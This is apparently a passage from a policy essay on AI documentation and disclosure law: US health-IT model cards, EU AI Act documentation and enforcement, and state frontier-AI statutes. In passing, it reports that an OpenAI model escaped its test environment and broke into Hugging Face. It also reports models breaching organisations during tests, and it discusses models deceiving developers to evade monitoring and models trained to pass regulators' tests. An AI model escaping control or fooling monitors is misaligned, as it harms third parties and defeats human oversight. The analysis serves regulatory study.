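The software had to present the attributes in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. According to Healthcare Dive, only a "limited set of identified users" had to have access, so a developer could comply without publishing anything. The hospital's pharmacists or safety committee might read the attributes, but its patients and outside researchers had no right to. This fitted the rule's purpose, which was to help a tool's users decide whether it was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, the test that AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification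 Criteria* describes. The readership was as narrow as for the documents a bank receives under an NDA, but the government set the list of contents, so the customer did not have to bargain for them.

The duty applied to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Hospitals also connect tools from other companies to their record systems. ONC had proposed that the software should clearly indicate when the attributes of another company's tool were unavailable, but it left this out of the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A hospital could therefore find no information about a third-party tool in the software and no note explaining why.

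Opinions differ on the duties of hospitals that build their own models. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online handbook on governing clinical AI, says that hospitals take on the developer's duties if such a model makes recommendations inside a certified record system. That goes further than Covington's account, in which the duty belongs to the software developer. Taking on those duties may still be sensible, since a hospital's own model can fail in the same ways as a vendor's.

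### How the requirement came to an end

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after the model cards became mandatory, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would have abolished them and also removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026), ONC estimated that all the proposed changes to the program, including the end of the model cards, would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer.

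The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association, whose members the cards were meant to help, asked ONC to keep the requirement as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. A large majority of commenters who addressed the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic.

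ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026. The rule removes 14 criteria instead of the planned 34 and keeps the privacy and security criteria. But it still abolishes the source attributes, and it ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both changes take effect on December 28, 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.5 billion.

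ONC's main reason was developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the cards, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. That is plausible, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient isn't going to read about training data. But the developers were reporting on a requirement that cost them money, and some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. If a committee read a card once and rejected the tool, that would not show up in a count of how often clinicians open the card.

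There is some evidence that hospitals used the cards this way. The handbook tells them to require the attributes before accepting a clinical AI tool, and reports that several academic medical centres adopted the format for their own models. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show that the cards led anyone to choose better software. A useful study would look for cases where a hospital refused a purchase or changed an alert threshold because of something in a card.

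ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A hospital that buys one will have to write the attributes into its contract and ask for them again with each update, and a rural hospital may have no more bargaining power than the three-branch bank. ONC doesn't expect hospitals to pay less, since its analysis assumes that developers will spend the savings on new technology instead of lowering prices.

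The requirement could return in some form. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules, including HTI-6, which HHS could propose before the end of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Reading the card and testing the model

If HTI-1 had applied in 2018, it might not have helped Epic's customers much. They already had an accuracy figure and a website with information about the model's training. An attentive hospital could have learned from a model card that Epic had checked its predictions against billing codes, which would have been a reason to doubt the 76%. The antibiotics might not have appeared on the card, since they do not clearly belong to any of the kinds of input on the list. Nobody could have predicted from these documents that the AUC at Michigan would be 0.63.

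Hospitals that test a model themselves still need its documentation. Epic's own tests of the second version showed that early scores were unreliable without a blood count, and Epic told hospitals to ignore them. Without that advice, a hospital might have had months of misleading alerts before it found the pattern. Documentation can also reveal a gap that the hospital's own data would not expose for years, such as a training set with very few pregnant patients.

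Even so, Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally. A basic test needs less data than the published studies might suggest. A hospital with 5,000 stays a year and sepsis in 3% of them would see 150 cases. If the model caught 60% of those, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150), or about eight percentage points. A test of that size could distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches a third, as the original did at Michigan, but it could not reliably detect a decline from 60% to 55%. It is harder to find someone who can define sepsis properly in the hospital's records and exclude alerts that came too late to matter.

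A hospital that tests a model privately protects only its own patients. The Michigan team published its results, so Epic's other customers could learn that the information sheet might not hold for them. Epic's next version changed the definition of sepsis that critics had objected to, although the timing alone does not prove that the study caused the change. Under an NDA with the usual exclusions, Michigan could still have published the 0.63 it measured, but if the information sheet had been confidential, it could not have said that Epic had promised at least 0.76. A hospital that wants to warn others therefore needs permission to publish the developer's accuracy figures alongside its own results, and it has the best chance of getting that permission before it signs.

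## The EU AI Act: one form, three recipients

Once the American model-card rule ends, hospitals will again depend on what vendors choose to tell them. In the European Union, companies that build products on someone else's model have had a legal right to documentation since August 2025, and regulators have a right to much more.

Both rights come from Article 53 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, has to keep one file for regulators and another for customers. The regulators' file, under Article 53(1)(a), covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The developer must hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority.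 The customers' file, under Article 53(1)(b), must give downstream providers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers that release a model openly, weights included, need neither file unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the customers' file. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, licence and input formats, along with the type and source of the training data and how the developer cleaned it. Annex XI, for regulators, adds the training process, computing power and energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it also includes the methods and results of safety testing.

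Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which outside experts finished in July 2025. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* combines most of the two annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

### One model on the form

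In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes 100 days on 12,000 chips and uses 35,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.

| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
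| Training computation | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| Size of training data | 1.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 1 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 100 days, and the chip-days | 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
| Energy for training | 35,000 MWh | 35,000 MWh | Nothing |
| Maximum input and output | Exact | Nothing | Exact |
| Type and source of data | Categories | Categories | Categories |
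| Cleaning of data | Description | Description | Description |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Training process and reasons for it | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Measures against bias | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Proof of the model's identity, such as a hash | If available | If available | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

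The regulators see their columns only if they ask. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, and each request must state its legal basis and cover only items strictly necessary for the task. According to the form's header, downstream providers are supposed to get their column without asking, but the code's text has developers publish contact details through which those providers can request the information.

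The AI Office's extra digit lets it check the developer's figures against each other. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. The estimate here is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³), or 2.9 × 10²⁵. The developer reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the AI Office could ask about the remaining quarter of the reported computation, which might be later training on human feedback or a second pass over some of the data. A national authority can't do this check because its figures put the estimate anywhere between 6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵, and the "10²⁵" it sees for computation could mean anything up to 10²⁶.

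National authorities can use the energy figure to narrow the tenfold range they are given for training compute. They get the energy figure to two significant figures, and 35,000 megawatt-hours is 1.26 × 10¹⁴ joules. An official who assumes that the chips performed between 2 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule can calculate that training took between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is only a twofold range. This does the developer little harm, because the official has to keep both figures confidential, but it suggests that the drafters considered each item separately.

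The downstream column is much emptier, probably because so many companies can request the information in it. Article 53 covers any provider of AI systems that intends to integrate the model, and a competitor could easily claim to be one. It would gain very little from learning only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters.

The fivefold range may fall short of the law, though, because Annex XII requires developers to give downstream providers the "number of parameters". A developer could answer that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. Signing the code doesn't settle the matter, because its drafters wrote that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

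The missing computation figure could also affect a customer that wants to modify the model heavily. A customer that knew the figure could use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations on modifications before taking on a provider's legal duties, while one that didn't would face the default limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a quarter as much. Few customers will come near either limit, but one that does would have good reason to ask for the figure.

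More customers would probably want the hash, to check that an unannounced update hasn't replaced the model they approved. The form does help somewhat with versions, because developers must list the versions the document covers, update the document when the model changes, and keep old copies for ten years after the model goes on the market.

### A loan tool built on the model

Suppose a software company uses the invented model to build a tool that rates loan applicants, and sells it to banks. The Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the company will have to meet requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. (High-risk systems built into regulated products,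 such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028.)

The company learns from the form what kinds of data the developer trained the model on, such as crawled web pages and licensed text, and how the developer filtered them. It does not learn which countries the text came from, how the training worked, or what the developer did about bias. It also doesn't learn how often the model makes mistakes, because the form has no item for test results. Annex XII doesn't list them either, but the annex is only a minimum. Article 53 separately requires the developer to explain the model's capabilities and limitations, which seems hard to do without giving any test results.

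An authority checking the loan tool could know more about the underlying model than the company that built the tool. It could obtain, through the AI Office, the supplier's account of its measures against bias, then question the company about problems described in that account, which the company has never seen.

This gap matters less than it may seem, because the form recommends only about 200 words on bias, and a description that short of a general-purpose model can't show whether a loan tool treats self-employed women fairly. The company would learn more by running pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or nationality. Under the new Article 4a, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, subject to strict safeguards, if it has no other way to detect and correct bias. The company may also have fewer obligations than its supplier under the Act's data rules.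 If a company develops a high-risk system without training a model, those rules apply only to the data it uses for testing. A company that only writes instructions for someone else's model could argue that this provision covers it.

The missing description matters more once a test has found a problem. If the tool underrates applicants from one region, the company can't tell whether the cause is the supplier's data, the supplier's later training or the company's own instructions. The company can change only its instructions, and may spend months rewriting them without fixing the problem.

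Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, gives builders of high-risk systems a stronger claim than the form does. They and their suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of openly released tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The amendments also made breaches punishable by fines. Like the other high-risk rules, the duty starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. The two companies still have to agree on what is necessary, which will not be easy for a small software company whose supplier is one of the largest AI developers.

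### Asking for more

Until then, a downstream provider that needs more than the form contains can request it under the code. Developers that signed the code promise to provide the additional information a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They must provide it within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This deadline binds only signatories, and Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025. Article 53 itself doesn't set a number of days.

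The loan-tool company could ask how the model performs on financial documents in Portuguese, or whether the supplier tested it for differences in results between men and women. Both questions concern limitations that matter for the tool. A request for the full list of training datasets would probably fail, because the company could do its job without the list. A request for the computation figure is harder to judge. A company that plans heavy modifications needs the figure to determine its legal duties, which seems to be the kind of need the rule describes.

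A developer can cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information from a customer, even when the customer's request is necessary. Both Article 53(1)(b) and the code protect intellectual property and confidential business information, and the developer makes the first decision about what that protection covers. Article 53(1)(a) does not include the same protection, so the Act gives the developer no equivalent reason to keep the regulators' file from the AI Office.

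A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice gives some idea of how far a developer can use trade secrecy to withhold information. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a company that scored people's creditworthiness had refused to explain its method to someone it had scored. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, reads the judgment as holding that trade secrets never justify a blanket refusal, and that an authority or a court, rather than the company, must weigh the interests in each case. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it does not directly govern requests between businesses, but a developer that refused every question from its customers would still have a weak legal position.

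If the developer refuses or ignores the request, the downstream provider can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the complaint channel the AI Office opened in August 2026, which covers technical documentation and information owed to downstream providers. A complaint might eventually produce an answer, but a company with a product to launch can't wait for an investigation and may not want to report a supplier it depends on.

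### Organisations that only use the finished tool

A bank that buys the loan tool is a deployer, not a downstream provider, because it doesn't build its own AI system. Article 53 therefore gives it no right to information from the model's developer. The bank can ask the software company, but that company may know little about how the model was trained and may have promised to keep what it does know confidential. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company will also have to supply instructions describing the tool's accuracy and limits.

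The bank has no obvious place to complain about the developer either. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the obligations of model developers, and the channel that covers those obligations is for downstream providers. Banks have audit rights over their technology suppliers under DORA, but a town council that buys a chatbot for its website has only its contract.

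If the bank instead connects the model to its own loan software and runs the result under its own name, it provides an AI system. It therefore counts as a downstream provider and can ask for everything in that column. It also takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, which are a heavy burden compared with the benefit of receiving a fairly short document.

### Whom Article 78 binds

Article 53(7) makes all information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets, subject to the confidentiality obligations in Article 78, but doesn't specify who must comply with them.

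The Act's confidentiality rules clearly bind the authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a duty on "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation" to respect the confidentiality of what they learn while carrying out their tasks. The duty protects investigations, court proceedings and national security as well as trade secrets, so others besides developers could object to a leak. For example, if an official told a customer which weaknesses the AI Office was investigating, that could damage the inquiry even if it revealed nothing of commercial value.

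Oliver and Bommasani summarise Article 78 as also requiring recipients to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". The wording describes a result but does not specify a standard, certificate or security level. Leaving this open is arguably reasonable, because measures adequate for a list of release dates would not be adequate for a model's weights. But a developer cannot easily check a regulator's security before sending it a file, and a legal duty does not keep intruders out, as a theft of files from another EU body has shown.

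It is uncertain whether Article 78 also binds the loan-tool company. Oliver and Bommasani write in their introductory note that the article obliges anyone who receives information in the form to keep it confidential, which would include private companies. The form's header mentions only the AI Office and national authorities. Article 53(7) supports the broad reading because it covers everything obtained under Article 53, including the documents that downstream providers obtain. The narrow reading fits the recital better, because building a loan tool is a business activity, and it would be odd to describe it as carrying out a task in the application of the Act.

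The narrow reading seems slightly more natural, but a careful developer will ask for an NDA rather than rely on either reading. Even if Article 78 binds customers, a contract gives the developer more precise terms to enforce. A customer would have little reason to object to an NDA that repeats the duty already presumed in the code. But it should refuse one that stops it from showing the documents to an authority or complaining to the Commission, because those terms would undermine the rights under which it received the documents.

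### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can ask for more than the form contains. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may request the documents a developer has to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The formal request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

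*Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It may ask for far more access than any customer had in the earlier cases, including source code, model weights, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which questions the testers ask and train the model to pass the tests.

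Experts who do this work must disclose their interests, and the Commission looks at their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess their information security before appointing them. The experts accept the same confidentiality duties as the authorities, plus the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence but has no veto.

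Gauci predicted in 2025 that these arrangements would work badly. He argued that companies could obstruct regulators merely by asserting that something was a trade secret, while regulators would have to prove that access was strictly necessary. He also argued that the Act had no procedure for resolving such disputes. He proposed time limits for justifying secrecy, secure facilities for inspection, and panels of experts bound by confidentiality.

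For general-purpose models, the 2026 rules address much of Gauci's criticism. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to supply a redacted version with a short description of every redaction. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The criticism still applies to national authorities that supervise other companies' AI systems, because the new rules don't cover those authorities. They may also have less money and expertise than the Commission to argue with a developer's lawyers.

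These rules also protect third parties whose documents end up in the Commission's file. Suppose the loan-tool company complains about its supplier and encloses its own test results. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the supplier has a right to see the evidence against it. The supplier receives redacted versions of the documents the Commission cites. A few named outside lawyers and experts may read the full file, but they may not share its contents with the supplier. If one of them goes to work for the supplier or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told. The loan-tool company should still assume that somebody working for its supplier will read what it sends.

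The Digital Omnibus left Articles 53, 78, 91 and 92 and the two annexes unchanged, but it extended the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For most of these systems, the AI Office can now enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can enter only premises in the EU, though many of the most capable models come from laboratories in California. It may use the information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act.

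National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, also gained a clearer way to get documents about AI systems. They can ask the national market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. This should help an equality body that suspects a loan tool of discrimination, but it also means one more office will hold a copy.

### Reports on risk, and requests from the public

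Because the invented model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the code's safety chapter also applies. A developer that signed this chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The report describes the risks the developer looked for, how it tested for them, what safeguards it added, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike the form, the developer must send the report without waiting for a request. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove commercially sensitive material from the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards, much as developers can under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

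A journalist who wanted the full report could request it under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. The law gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that EU institutions hold, including documents that companies have sent them. But its exemptions require the Commission to refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. The Commission must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an ongoing investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

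A Model Report that explains how close a model came to helping with a biological weapon would very likely fall under the security exemption, which no public interest can override. A developer's explanation of why it released a model despite a known fault is harder to classify. It may embarrass the company without helping any competitor, and the public has an obvious interest in it. The Commission would normally consult the developer before releasing such a document, and could release part of it. The developer should therefore be able to explain what harm would come from publishing each passage it wants to keep secret.

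### Mythos and the limits of asking

Before August 2026, the AI Office could not enforce any of these powers over general-purpose models. Without them, the Commission could do little that spring to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had set off a debate about cybersecurity. Anthropic had given access only to selected technology partners and security companies. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described "good exchanges" but would not speculate about whether access would follow. The British government's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested the model directly.

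OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. Regnier said the same outcome would be ideal in the talks with Anthropic. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused access or was never asked for it.

The Decoder took the episode as evidence that EU regulators depend on companies to volunteer access. That was true in the spring, but it is less true now that the Commission can fine a developer for refusing. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply only once a developer places a model on the EU market, and a developer could argue that a preview restricted to a few partners outside the EU doesn't count. The models that most worry regulators may spend their first months in such previews.

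### The first formal requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The office can now request documentation, run evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The timing was awkward for the industry because in July an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30, Anthropic had also disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests.

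The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents companies in such matters, considers misleading. The title could confuse a recipient because a company may decline to answer a "simple request" when the AI Office investigates an AI system, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested".

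According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Article 53 requires every developer to publish this summary, so the AI Office was using a confidential channel to obtain a public document. Copyright holders need the summary to find out whether a developer may have used their work, and an answer that only the AI Office could read would not help them.

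The AI Office can also learn what a developer leaves out of its answers, because it runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with one. People who use the tool can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. When a developer tells the Office that its monitoring is thorough, one of its own staff may already have reported otherwise.

The Commission plans to test models as well as review documents. By September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the spring, a journalist had asked Regnier how the Commission would keep unauthorized people from gaining access to a model like Mythos, and he gave no details. The safeguards needed depend largely on where the model runs. If the Commission tests it on the developer's computers,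 no second copy of the weights is needed, but the developer controls the equipment, so the Commission has to trust that it has switched off logging. If the Commission runs the model itself, it can keep its tests secret but must protect the weights from theft by criminals and foreign governments.

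## California, New York and Illinois: redacted publication and confidential filings

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over unpublished documents. Regulators in California, New York and Illinois have much weaker rights. They mostly read the same redacted documents as the public, plus a few confidential filings.

All three states regulate frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall outside all three laws, although it would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious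 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example.

### What California developers publish and what they may remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

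When the developer releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Frontier developers with less revenue have to give only the basic facts. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish a model's training compute or architecture.

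A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the removed text for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

A developer's framework might include the questions it uses to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent. The developer could redact the questions and explain that they would be useful to an attacker. Readers would still know that the test exists and why they can't see the questions. But if the developer redacted the score at which it would refuse to release the model, and gave "trade secret" as the reason, readers could not tell whether the limit was strict or lax. SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to see the score either.

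The state attorney general, who alone can seek civil penalties under the act, can challenge such a redaction. SB 53 permits only necessary redactions, so a document with needless ones arguably does not comply, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would have to suspect a problem from the developer's own description of the redaction, then use general investigative powers or a lawsuit to get the missing text. The developer should still have that text because of the five-year rule.

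### Confidential summaries of internal use

Developers often use a new model themselves before they release it, for instance to write code or help train its successor. The transparency report comes after this period, so SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

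The right to redact covers only documents that the developer publishes, so it doesn't extend to these summaries. The developer has little need to redact them anyway, because it writes them itself and the act sets no minimum contents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that when a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it. SB 53 weakens this incentive somewhat, because the developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses internal risk, and then has to follow the framework.

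The office must restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know" and guard them against unauthorized access. The summaries are also exempt from California's public-records law, as are reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees. The office can withhold all of these without weighing the public interest in each case, whereas the European Commission must weigh it before withholding a document for commercial reasons. The legislature justified the exemption by citing threats to public safety and to the handling of incidents, and did not mention trade secrets.

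This secrecy also restricts what California can do with the summaries. The act lets the office share incident reports and employee reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but this permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. It is unclear whether the office may show them even to the attorney general. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the summaries may be the state's best source of information relevant to national security, an area where the federal government usually leads.

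Incident reports are a poor substitute. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report must include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that even the July break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified.

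### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original with text close to California's. Some later summaries still give different figures from the amended law. For example, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York's threshold is 100 deaths or injuries, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses 50, as do California and Illinois.

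Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York and Illinois both copied California's grounds for redaction, its duty to describe each redaction, and the five-year rule.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
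| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer decides | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Express power to pass summaries to other public bodies | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Express right of regulators to unredacted frameworks | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on contracts that stop safety staff from reporting dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
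| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's rule on sharing is the most useful of these differences. If an internal-use summary shows that a model has become much better at attacking computer networks, the New York office can send it to a federal agency, and the copy it sends stays exempt from the state's public-records law. But the summaries are less protected, because the office has to take "reasonable" rather than "necessary" precautions and isn't required to consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing them, though it may.

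### What a useful summary would contain

None of the three laws lists what an internal-use summary should cover. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests 15 questions, in four groups, for a developer to answer.

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to the company's public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and how much of the company's internal computing it takes up.
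- **Usage:** what tasks it does, whether it works without human steering for seconds, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to get the model to fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it would do if the model behaved in a worrying way.

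The questions apply to any model that does work important to the company's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use the same model. This is sensible because a model that customers use to write emails may pose a different risk when it can change the code that trains its successor.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public general or redacted summaries, and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. For example, a developer could tell the public that it uses a model for "coding assistance", and tell an auditor which parts of the training process the model works on and with how much autonomy. It could tell auditors and regulators that a model belongs to a new family shortly before telling the public, so that competitors don't learn early about a new training run. It would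 publish computing figures in a general form, and share details such as hours of chip time under an NDA or in a confidential report to a regulator. To keep testing manageable, it would report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Charnock and colleagues support the scheme with arguments and examples but do not test it. One of their examples suggests that general figures can be informative. Anthropic disclosed that its staff became about four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. This gives some indication of the pace of its research without revealing how many chips it used. They concede that confidentiality cannot protect a developer from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, but argue that the developer benefits from finding problems early. This argument holds for faults the developer would want to fix anyway. It is less convincing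 if the developer has knowingly reduced human review to move faster, which is the case where a voluntary scheme would probably fail.

New York is in the best position to adopt these questions because its new office can make rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements. In California, SB 53 expressly lets the state's office make rules only about which federal standards count as equivalent.

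### Whether Illinois regulators can see the whole audit report

From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Illinois rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and redaction. Law firms' accounts differ on how regulators get the audit report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says developers must provide a copy on request and does not mention redaction. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* say developers must send a redacted copy without being asked.

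Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the act requires the developer to publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and to send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both offices can also request access to the report, but only "with redactions", on the same grounds as for published documents. Those grounds include trade secrets, so the audit rules never entitle a regulator to read the whole report.

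The right to make a request may still have some use. The act doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer might remove more from the published copy than the listed grounds allow. A regulator could then use a request to insist on a copy with only the permitted redactions.

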